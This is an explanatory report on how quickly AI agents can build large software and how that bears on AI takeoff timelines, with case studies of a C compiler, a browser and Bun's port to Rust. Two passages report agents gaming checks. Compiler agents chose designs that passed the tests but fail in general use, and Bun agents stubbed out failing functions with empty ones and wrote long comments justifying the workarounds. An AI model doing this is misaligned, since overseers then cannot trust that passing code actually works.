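# How fast could highly capable AI produce large software systems, and how would that affect takeoff timelines?

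## What counts as a large software system, and what does takeoff mean?

Some forecasters argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could produce software systems of millions of lines in days or hours, and that this would shorten the time between today's AI and AI that transforms the world. They reason that AI systems are software, and people improve them largely by writing more software, so a machine that programs very fast might also improve AI very fast.

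Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, is a convenient test case. Open Hub's *Chromium (Google Chrome)*, a page of project statistics, lists 2,687 contributors and about 175,000 changes in the year to July 2026, when the program was already many years old. Suppose a company used AI to build an equivalent browser from scratch in five days. How much sooner would far more capable AI arrive as a result?

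Producing large software systems quickly could affect takeoff timelines a lot or hardly at all, because the effect depends on four different achievements: writing code, finishing a working system, speeding up AI research and changing the world. A large gain at one stage can be a small gain at the next. AI might write all the code for a web browser by the second day, but the browser could still crash on half the web. Finishing the browser would not in itself produce a better AI model. Even with a better model, it may take years of building factories, running clinical trials and passing legislation before ordinary life looks different.

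### Sizes and human effort

In this report, a large software system is a program or set of programs with roughly 100,000 or more lines of code, which would take human engineers months to years to write. Many familiar programs are far larger. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is one of the largest. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology writer sk ran several counting tools on the June 2026 development version and found 43.2 million lines across all files, about 32.5 million of them code after excluding blank lines, comments and unrecognised files. *Lines of Code of various Open-Source Projects* (January 2024) lists 31.0 million lines for Chrome, 18.9 million for LLVM and 15.8 million for GCC. LLVM and GCC are the two best-known open-source compilers, programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Even bash, the command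 interpreter on many Linux machines, has 249,000 lines.

People add code to large software systems slowly. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* reproduces averages from Steve McConnell, a writer on software estimation: 2,600 lines per person per year on a project of 100,000 lines, 2,000 on one of a million and 1,600 on one of ten million. At 250 working days a year, that is about ten lines a day on the smallest of these projects and about six on the largest. A programmer can type ten lines in a few minutes, but the averages divide the finished code by all the staff time that went into it, including design, testing and repair. On the largest projects, rates range from 300 to 5,000 lines per person per year.

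The fall in productivity with size is the main idea behind COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 and many counting tools still apply. Its basic version needs only the number of lines. For the easiest class of project, which Boehm called "organic", effort in person-months is 2.4 × K^1.05, where K is the size in thousands of lines, and the schedule in months is 2.5 × effort^0.38. For a system of a million lines, K is 1,000 and effort is 2.4 × 1,412, or about 3,400 person-months, which is roughly 280 years of one person's work. The schedule is 55 months, with an average team of about 62. The difference between the total work (280 years) and the calendar time from start to finish (55 months) matters a good deal for AI.

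The same formulas give the following for real systems.

| System | Lines of code | Effort (person-years) | Calendar time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 32.5 million | 10,900 | 18 |
| Chrome | 31.0 million | 10,400 | 18 |
| LLVM | 18.9 million | 6,200 | 15 |
| GCC | 15.8 million | 5,100 | 14 |
| Git (tracks changes to code) | 580,000 | 160 | 3.7 |
| bash | 249,000 | 66 | 2.6 |

These figures are probably accurate to within a factor of several. Boehm fitted the model to 63 projects at one aerospace company, none longer than 100,000 lines, so the Linux row extrapolates to a system more than 300 times as large. The choice of software class matters even more. With Boehm's coefficients for "embedded" software, which is tightly bound to hardware, the kernel would need about 78,000 person-years instead of 10,900. LWN, a Linux news site, reported one speaker's complaint that COCOMO routinely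 yields "enormous numbers" that nobody can back with data. Fernandez-Ramil, Izquierdo-Cortazar and Mens compared an early version of the model with 11 open-source projects of 0.6 to 5.3 million lines and found that it fit poorly, and that the open-source teams looked more productive than the commercial teams in the model. So a claim that AI did "ten thousand person-years of work" in a week usually rests on a formula like this one, and nobody has timed people doing the same work.

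### Why lines of code measure size poorly

Line counts differ partly because of how the lines are counted. Debian, which packages software for its own version of Linux, lists about 49.7 million lines across all languages for a Chromium release from roughly the same date as the 31.0 million count above. One popular tool misses about two million lines of the Linux kernel because it does not recognise a file format. The counts also mix different kinds of code. AMD's graphics driver accounts for about 6.35 million lines of the kernel, and sk relays a remark by Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, that roughly a third of one large batch of changes consisted of register definitions for AMD hardware, mostly generated data.

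A deeper problem with counting lines is that good programmers often improve a program by shortening it. In 1982, managers at Apple began asking programmers to report how many lines they had written each week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the company's graphics code to run six times faster with 2,000 fewer lines, so he wrote "-2000" on the form.

The most extreme example to date comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.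 Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. The theorem statements are identical, and the compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

Sernau described how the group cut the code to 76,000 lines. They expanded the definitions into one long flat proof, simplified across the old file boundaries, and packed the result up again, though some parts needed entirely new arguments. Removing dead code would not have been enough. Volunteers had already tried it and found that deleting everything the final theorems never used would save only about 8%, according to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 76,000 figure excludes comments and blank lines, which bring the total to 113,000.

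COCOMO was never meant for proofs, but applied to the two line counts, it gives about 5,500 person-years for the first version and 19 for the second, though both prove the same theorems. The lower figure doesn't cover the whole job, because the short proof is a rewrite of the long one and the argument had already been found. Line count is a poor measure of work here. A human team spends time on every line, so its line counts loosely track effort. A language model can produce extra lines with little effort, and its proofs often seem to be longer than necessary. Anthropic's largely machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, ran to about 13 million lines of Lean, 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate.

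McConnell concludes that lines of code are a terrible measure but that the alternatives are worse. That seems fair when comparing two human-written systems, one of 100,000 lines and one of ten million. It is much less convincing when comparing AI-written code with human code, where what the program can do is a better measure.

### How a language model writes code

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are units of text often a few characters long, and customers pay by the token. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes code the same way it writes prose.

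An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can find out whether its program runs, which a model that only writes cannot. The model writes an instruction to edit a file or start a program, the computer carries it out, and the result comes back as more text for the model to continue from. The model draws on the whole record at each turn, and providers charge less for the part it has already processed, known as cached input. A harness is the program that starts the agents, gives them tasks and returns test results to them.

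Those results usually come from a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. In software engineering, an oracle is a trusted program or test that determines whether an output is correct. For example, an old compiler can be the oracle for a new one, because a program should behave the same whichever compiler translated it. A task is easily checked if it has a test that is automatic, cheap and quick enough to run often. Lean proofs are among the easiest things to check, while it is much harder to test whether people will like using a new browser.

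A trained model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can run as many copies as there are chips to hold them. The copies are equally able, but they do not share a memory. In one example documented by Anthropic, a person and a coordinating model worked on mathematics in a single fifty-four-hour conversation. The coordinator did almost none of the mathematics itself. It launched other instances and gave each a written brief with the target, the earlier reports to read and a control case to try. Each instance had access only to its brief and the files it was told to read, so it lacked any information the coordinator had left out.

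Running more copies of an AI speeds up a project only to the extent that the work can be split among them. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, nobody can test a browser's page layout before the layout code exists. The longest chain of steps that must be done in order is called the critical path, and it sets a minimum calendar time that adding more agents cannot reduce.

### Timelines and takeoff

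A "timeline" is a forecaster's estimate of the date when AI will reach a stated level of capability. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and "takeoff speed" refers to how long that period lasts. People often discuss timelines and takeoff speed as if they were the same quantity.

Authors often refer to two levels of capability. AI research automation is the point at which AI does nearly all the work of improving AI, though authors set the exact threshold differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI research automation would happen inside a few companies and could come well before transformative AI, which would affect everyone. Some authors expect a software intelligence explosion between the two, in which AI improves AI software, the improved AI does the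 same work better, and progress accelerates without needing more chips.

To judge how close AI is to any of this, many forecasters look at its time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take over it, at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time, usually half. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, the shortest a matter of seconds and the longest about thirty hours, timed skilled people on most of them, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

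probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the time horizon.

An AI with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people ten hours, though the AI itself may finish or fail in twenty minutes. Half is a low standard for software that customers depend on, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. Human time also depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

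A takeoff that starts later can be shorter, and can even end earlier. If AI research automation arrives in January 2029, when chips are scarce, and the takeoff lasts six years, AI far beyond human ability arrives in January 2035. If automation instead arrives in January 2032, after three more years of chip production, companies can run many more AI copies and experiments from the first day. If that shortens the takeoff to one year, AI far beyond human ability arrives in January 2033, two years earlier than in the first case.

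In this second world, fast coding might bring automation forward to January 2031. If the takeoff still lasts one year, it would end in January 2032 instead of January 2033. But coding agents might already have used up the easy improvements by 2031, in which case the takeoff would last two years and still end in January 2033.

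## How fast could code be written if only computation set the limit?

The argument for very fast software production has four premises: language models write faster than people, many copies of a model can run at once, the copies can write the parts of a large project separately, and checking those parts takes little effort. If all four hold, the number of chips a company owns is the main limit on how soon it can produce a ten-million-line program.

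Two writers made versions of this argument before agents could build anything large. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI would make software abundant but gave almost no numbers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, estimated how fast models would run and how many copies could run, and some of his estimates can now be compared with real models.

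### Drexler's implementation capacity

In *The Platform*, Drexler writes that AI will expand "general implementation capacity", people's ability to achieve broad goals by building and using complex systems at scale. He divides this work into five stages: design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. Software almost skips production, because making another copy of a finished program may only require downloading it.

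In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* (2024), Drexler considers what would follow if people could develop flawless software "easily, quickly, and at scale". He expects a general model to discuss the project with its users and then direct specialised models that write, criticise and test the code. So that checking takes little computation, the models would write a mathematical proof alongside the code, and a small, simple program would accept or reject the proof. Bad attempts would then take up search time but would not end up in the product.

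People would still have to decide what the software should do. Drexler expects this to take almost no effort for properties that everyone wants, such as not crashing, and potentially little effort for replacing an existing system. For new kinds of software, he expects people to have to explore the options and choose. Rebuilding a browser like Chrome is mostly replacement, so it fits his argument better than inventing a product nobody has used.

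Drexler's essays give reasons to think fast production is possible, but very little help in estimating how fast. He comes closest in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, which is about AI research. He writes that automation could cut the work of joining many AI components from years to months or weeks, and expert work from months to days. He also says teams that once spent months on one design would test hundreds at the same time. But he doesn't derive these durations from a number of chips or a generation speed, and he deliberately sets dates aside. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he also says little about the order in which the various impacts would arrive.

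### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, forecast the properties of a hypothetical 2030 model. He took human thinking speed to be 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens a minute (roughly 8 a second). GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced tokens at almost exactly that rate, 493 a minute, when he measured it in April 2023. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, and he gave even odds that the model's speed would be between half and twenty times human speed.

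Steinhardt based his estimate of the number of copies on the computation used in training, which is so large that anyone able to train a model can also run many copies of it. The computation that trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, could have generated about 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of nonstop human thinking. Projecting this ratio forward, he estimated that the 2030 model's training computation could produce 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish that work in 2.4 months.

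Models passed the speed forecast about four years early. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an ordinary speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a mid-2026 model. Steinhardt's guess about autonomy also looks too cautious. He thought the 2030 model would work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside direction. Anthropic reports on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that Fable 5.2 ran loosely defined engineering work for days in testing, and in each of those days it would produce several human days' worth of tokens.

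### A lower bound on calendar time

Neither author turned the argument into a formula for a single project, but a simple one gives the shortest possible calendar time:

T ≥ max( W / (N × s), C / s )

T is the calendar time in seconds, W is the total number of tokens all the copies have to write, N is the number of copies, s is the speed of one copy in tokens per second, and C is the number of tokens on the critical path. The expression on the left is the time the project would take if the copies shared the work perfectly. The expression on the right is the time the critical path takes, however many copies there are. The project takes at least as long as the larger of the two.

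A program of ten million lines, at 10 tokens a line, contains 100 million tokens. One copy of an AI model writing 100 tokens a second would take 11.6 days to write it, and 1,000 copies sharing the work would take about 17 minutes. This assumes that the copies write every line once and get it right. In real projects, agents have written roughly 1,300 output tokens for each finished line, because they also plan, debug and rewrite. At that rate the program would require 13 billion tokens, which 1,000 copies would write in about 36 hours.

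Suppose the copies must write one million of the project's tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, this takes 2.8 hours.

| Tokens per finished line | Copies | Time to write all tokens | Time for the chain | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 10 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1,300 | 1 | 4.1 years | 2.8 hours | 4.1 years |
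| 1,300 | 1,000 | 36 hours | 2.8 hours | 36 hours |
| 1,300 | 13,000 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

So a chain of this length would rule out the 17-minute figure. The largest number of copies that can help is W divided by C, which is 100 at 10 tokens a line and 13,000 at 1,300 tokens a line.

The formula is also fairly tight if the copies need no time to coordinate and none sits idle while a task is ready. At any moment, either every copy is busy or the critical path is getting shorter. All the copies can be busy at once for at most W / (N × s), and the critical path can keep getting shorter for at most C / s. The writing therefore takes at most the sum of these times, which is 39 hours for 1,000 copies at 1,300 tokens a line.

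Thirteen billion tokens equal about 50 years of nonstop human thinking by Steinhardt's conversion. The company he imagines in 2030 would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years, so on his numbers the computation for one such program would be trivial. But the formula covers only the time spent generating text. Compiling, running tests and waiting for people to make decisions would take additional time.

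### Generation speeds in 2026

A speed of 100 tokens a second is between ordinary and premium service today. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page, which tracks the cloud company's live traffic, lists a median of 84 tokens a second for the fast version of an OpenAI model released in September 2026. Anthropic sells a fast setting for some of its models at twice the normal price. According to its *Fast mode* documentation, the setting runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast with no loss of ability.

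Specialised chips generate tokens much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on Cerebras's own site, reports that this is 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5. According to *Cerebras*, a newsletter article on the company, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a lightweight coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware, exceeded 1,000 tokens a second in February 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports a goal of up to 3,000 tokens a second for a cloud service that sends each phase of a model's work to the type of chip that handles it best.

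| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed | Time for a million-token chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 | 34 hours |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 6 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast (median) | 84 | 10 | 3.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (peak) | 750 | 90 | 22 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 120 | under 17 minutes |
| Gimlet and Cerebras (goal) | 3,000 | 360 | 6 minutes |

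Most of the high figures are peaks, and an agent rarely gets their full benefit because it waits for the first token each time it calls the model. Anthropic notes that its fast setting does little to reduce this delay. Vercel's median wait for GPT-6 Astra is 1.1 seconds. If an agent's typical step is 200 tokens, that wait brings the step to 3.5 seconds at 84 tokens a second and 1.4 seconds at 750. The agent therefore becomes only about two and a half times as fast when generation becomes about nine times as fast.

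Memory speed is the main reason models don't write faster. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up), and it can't start the next token until it finishes the current one. Dividing the rate at which a chip reads memory by the size of the model therefore gives a rough speed limit. Steinhardt's example is Nvidia's A100, a 2020 graphics processor (GPU) that reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second. With a model of 175 billion parameters, at one byte each, it can generate about 12 tokens a second. Cerebras builds a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which leaves room for much faster memory on the chip, though this memory takes up far more space per gigabyte and costs far more.

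Another route is to split one model across many GPUs, so that each reads only a small part of it. Steinhardt estimated that spreading GPT-3 over 576 GPUs instead of eight would make it about 30 times as fast. GPUs have kept improving too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports token generation at up to eight times the standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so very fast modes don't depend on one unusual supplier.

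Models can also finish sooner by writing less. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes OpenAI's newest models as better at demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. GitLab, which runs a platform for software teams, compared two earlier models in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra used 42.7% fewer tokens per run than GPT-5.6 Sol and finished a typical run 43.4% faster. But it solved 63.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the time saved per solved task was roughly 31%.

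### Trading copies for speed

The formula treats the number of copies and their speed as independent, but on a fixed set of chips they compete. By Steinhardt's estimate, a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. Total output then falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model at five times human speed reaches 125 times human speed, and the same chips produce a fifth as much text. (His essay goes on to give 360,000 copies at the higher speed, which doesn't fit his own rule. On the same chips, 1.8 million copies would become 14,400.)

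If the company with 1,000 copies at 100 tokens a second chooses k = 3, it has 37 copies at 900 tokens a second. The million-token chain then takes 19 minutes instead of 2.8 hours, but writing 13 billion tokens takes four and a half days instead of 36 hours. The switch would save time overall only if the agents needed far fewer tokens. At 10 tokens a line, it would reduce the lower bound from 2.8 hours to 50 minutes.

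The trade-off between speed and number of copies depends on the hardware. Cerebras's chips presumably offer a better one than the GPUs Steinhardt had in mind, but some trade-off remains. OpenAI opened its 750-token service to a small group of customers first and said it would expand access as capacity grew, so a customer who can buy one very fast copy may not be able to buy a thousand.

### Which software splits into parts?

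There is good evidence that many copies can run at once. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents", which are agents working under its direction. Whether a thousand agents finish much sooner than fifty depends on the software being built.

The million-token chain in the example was a generous assumption. At 1,300 tokens a line, one copy finishes only about 770 lines in a million tokens. Keeping every chain that short would require splitting the ten million lines into about 13,000 pieces that can be written independently. If the smallest sensible piece is 20,000 lines and one copy writes each piece, the project takes at least 72 hours at 100 tokens a second, even with a million copies.

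Steinhardt expected AI to have the most effect on work that people can break into reliable subtasks in advance, or that has a clear automatic measure of progress. Software with many similar parts around a stable core often meets both conditions. Drivers, the programs that let an operating system control particular devices, are one example. A printer driver and a graphics driver both interact with the core of the system but seldom with each other, so two agents can write them without reading each other's code. A browser's decoders for different image formats can also be written separately, because published standards already define what each must do. Translating an old program into a new language is usually easy to divide too. The old files mark the boundaries between tasks, and the old program can serve as the oracle for checking the new code.

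Distributed systems are much harder to split among agents. These programs run on several machines and must keep their data consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. Ten independent events can occur in about 3.6 million orders, and a mistake may appear in only a few of them. Two agents could each write half of such a system and pass their own tests, but the combined system could lose a customer's payment because each agent assumed the other half would resend a lost message. Someone has to work out the rules for the whole system before the agents can safely write the parts.

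Intricate algorithms are hard to split up for a different reason. The part of a compiler that selects which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage may be fairly short, but all its lines depend on the same few ideas, and most of the work is finding them. Extra copies can try different approaches at the same time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 60 copies have about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The true chance is probably lower, because copies of the same model are likely to miss the same ideas. Adding copies also doesn't shorten any single attempt.

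Many large systems contain both kinds of code. A ten-million-line program might have a core of 5,000 lines that one agent has to write in order before work on the rest can start. At 1,300 tokens a line, the core takes 18 hours at 100 tokens a second and 2.4 hours at 750. A sensible company would pay for the fastest service to write the core and use slower, cheaper copies for the rest. These times may be too short, because difficult lines probably need more than the average number of tokens.

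In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to get around obstacles such as indivisible work by restructuring large jobs into components that suit AI, or by replacing a whole process instead of speeding up its steps. A team starting from scratch could choose a design with many small parts and precise rules for how they connect, and might accept some duplicated code to reduce waiting. A team replacing a system that other programs already depend on would have less freedom, since those programs may rely on its existing connections.

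Formal specifications, which Drexler also favours, would help here too. If each part has an exact mathematical description, an agent can rely on the description of a neighbouring part before anyone has written its code, which could make even distributed systems easier to divide. But writing the specifications would move much of the hardest thinking to the start of the project, onto the critical path, where adding more copies of the AI can do little to speed it up.

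## What large systems have AI agents built, and how long did each take?

Several companies have used teams of AI agents to build large software systems, and in 2026 they published enough detail to compare how much calendar time the projects took. The fastest took six days to two weeks, and the slowest took about five months. Most of the systems have between 100,000 and about a million lines of code, and even the biggest are much smaller than Chrome or the Linux kernel.

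Some agents translated a working program from one programming language into another. Others wrote a new version of a familiar kind of program, such as a compiler, and at least one team built a product that had no earlier version.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a February 2026 attempt to have 16 agents write a C compiler in the programming language Rust. He wanted the compiler to depend on no other software, produce optimised code and work for several kinds of processor. He made a few design decisions and left the rest to the agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Compiling the Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C, is a hard test for any C compiler.

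An agent tends to stop partway through a long job and wait for a person to reply. Carlini's harness got round this with a loop only a few lines long. It starts an agent with standing instructions: break the problem into small pieces, keep notes on progress, work out what to do next and carry on until the compiler is perfect. When that session ends, the loop starts a new one with the same instructions. The new agent remembers nothing of the old session, so it begins by reading the notes and the code. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. (One agent ended its own loop by accident when it shut down every command shell on its machine, including the one running the loop.)

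Sixteen of these loops ran at the same time, each with its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name into a shared folder, where it acted as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one claim and the other agent had to choose a different task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, sent the result to the shared version and removed the lock. No agent was in charge, and Carlini gave them no other way to communicate.

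The locks worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, which made 16 agents no better than one.

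Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, the established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would take about ten rounds to find one bad file among a thousand. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further search to find those.

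Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and other feedback of this sort. The agents couldn't tell how much time had passed and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, but samples differed between agents so that together they covered the whole test suite. He also gave some agents permanent jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer might.

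The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families, and it compiles the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. By the COCOMO formula, a human team would need about 22 months to write a program of that size, though the formula presumably assumes a more finished product.

The compiler can't replace GCC. Its programs are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. It also calls GCC to produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start up on x86 machines, the usual type in PCs, because its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded,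 because new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. He thinks the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, read through the code and its history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) calls it "a competent textbook implementation", the kind of thing a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The first major change to the code set out the basic architecture, which closely resembled LLVM's, and Lattner found nothing new in the design. The agents couldn't look anything up, but Lattner thinks Claude had LLVM and GCC in its training data and in effect translated large parts of them into Rust.

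Lattner's main criticism is that the agents made several design choices that helped the compiler pass the tests but would not work for C programs in general. He expects the compiler to do poorly outside its test suite, and says the bug reports seem to confirm this. He still regards the compiler as a milestone, because the agents kept the parts of a large system consistent with one another, which earlier coding tools could not do.

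### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used far more agents on a bigger project. Its chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, told a conference in April 2026 that agents had written a web browser of about 1.3 million lines in six days. He said the browser had a lot of bugs but could load Google's page.

*Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) connects this story to FastRender, a browser project by the Cursor engineer Wilson Lin. FastRender took a few weeks, and its longest continuous run lasted about a week, so the six days probably refer to that run. Lin said that hundreds of agents or more worked at the same time and that about 99% of their code compiled. In a demonstration, the browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN, with black boxes in place of some pictures.

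Cursor's description of the browser as built "from scratch" is doubtful. The most important part of a browser is its engine, which turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. According to Buntz, FastRender uses Servo, an engine that began at Mozilla, and Taffy, an existing library that works out page layout. One agent also added an optional connection to QuickJS, an existing program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The project's files contain 3.16 million lines of Rust source, but these include other people's code, test material and the agents' working notes. The line counts therefore give little idea of how much of the browser's behaviour the agents produced themselves.

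Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called FastRender's code "a tangle of spaghetti" and said its design could never support a real web engine. A bad design is a more serious problem than a long list of bugs, because agents can fix bugs one by one but may have to start again if the design is wrong. Terzian supports using AI to build a web engine, but with much more human involvement.

Buntz points out that Google's team, which was small at first, took about 29 months to build the first version of Chrome. Unlike FastRender, that version was ready for the public, so dividing 29 months by six days would not give a valid speed-up. Cursor did show that hundreds of agents can add to the same program for days and still have something that runs.

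A developer of Ladybird, another new browser, used agents under much closer human control to port its JavaScript engine to Rust, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). The developer decided what to translate, in what order and what the new code should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte. The port took about two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines, roughly a fiftieth of what Cursor's agents wrote in six days. The developer estimated that the port would have taken several months by hand.

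### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The port of Bun to Rust used dozens of agents and an exact standard of this kind. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, installs the packages they need and runs their tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves. If they forget to, or do it twice, the program leaks memory or crashes, and Bun had many such bugs. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

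Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well, working on nothing else, would have needed about a year to translate it to Rust by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had early access to Claude Fable 5.

Bun was unusually well suited to the experiment. Its tests are written in TypeScript, so they work the same way whatever language Bun itself is written in. On one Linux system, they make about 1.39 million separate checks. Sumner also asked for a nearly literal, file-by-file translation, so a person or an agent could compare the two versions side by side.

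At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, usually in groups of four. One agent in each group made a change, and two others reviewed it without seeing the reasoning behind it. The reviewers were instructed to assume the change was wrong. The fourth agent then applied their corrections. In one case, the reviewers found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

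The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI* gives durations for most of the stages, and Sumner's own records supply the others:

- **Preparation, about three hours plus a short trial.** Sumner and Claude worked out a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
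- **Sorting out the process, about a day.** Two minutes into the full run, agents began using Git commands that removed one another's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code.
- **Translating the files, about two days.** None of the code worked at the end of this stage.
- **Fixing compiler errors, about 12 hours.** There were around 16,000 errors, and the agents fixed them between midnight and late morning while the human team slept.
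- **Passing the tests on one machine, about two days.** The first goal was simply to make Bun start and print its version number.
- **Passing the tests on all six platforms, about three days.** The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the first two days. The last platform to pass was Windows, on 11 May.
- **Clean-up and remaining failures, nearly three days.** Tests that had passed sometimes failed again, and agents also removed duplicate code. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code on 14 May, 11 days after the start.

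Translation took two days, but agents wrote most of the code in nine hours. According to Sumner's hourly log, they added about 758,000 lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May, some of which agents later replaced. Those nine hours were about 3% of the project's duration.

Token counts also indicate that neither the port nor the C compiler project came close to the limit set by generation speed. The port's total output was 690 million tokens. Cerebras's speed comparison implies that Fable 5 writes about 68 tokens a second, so 64 agents writing without a break would need about 44 hours to produce that much. The port took six times as long. The same calculation for the C compiler gives about 36 hours, if Opus 4.6 is about as fast, and that project took two weeks.

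Some of the delay at Bun was avoidable. Sumner forgot to raise the disk speed on the rented server, and a single slow search could stop all reading and writing for minutes. The server also ran out of disk space and crashed several times, partly because some of Bun's tests deliberately push a machine to its limits. At one point, agents started removing compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed them writing long comments to justify such workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

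### How well the new Bun works

The translation introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version performed a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves that type of check out of finished programs, so a feature worked in the developers' test builds but broke for users. In another case, an agent never replaced a placeholder number, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit.

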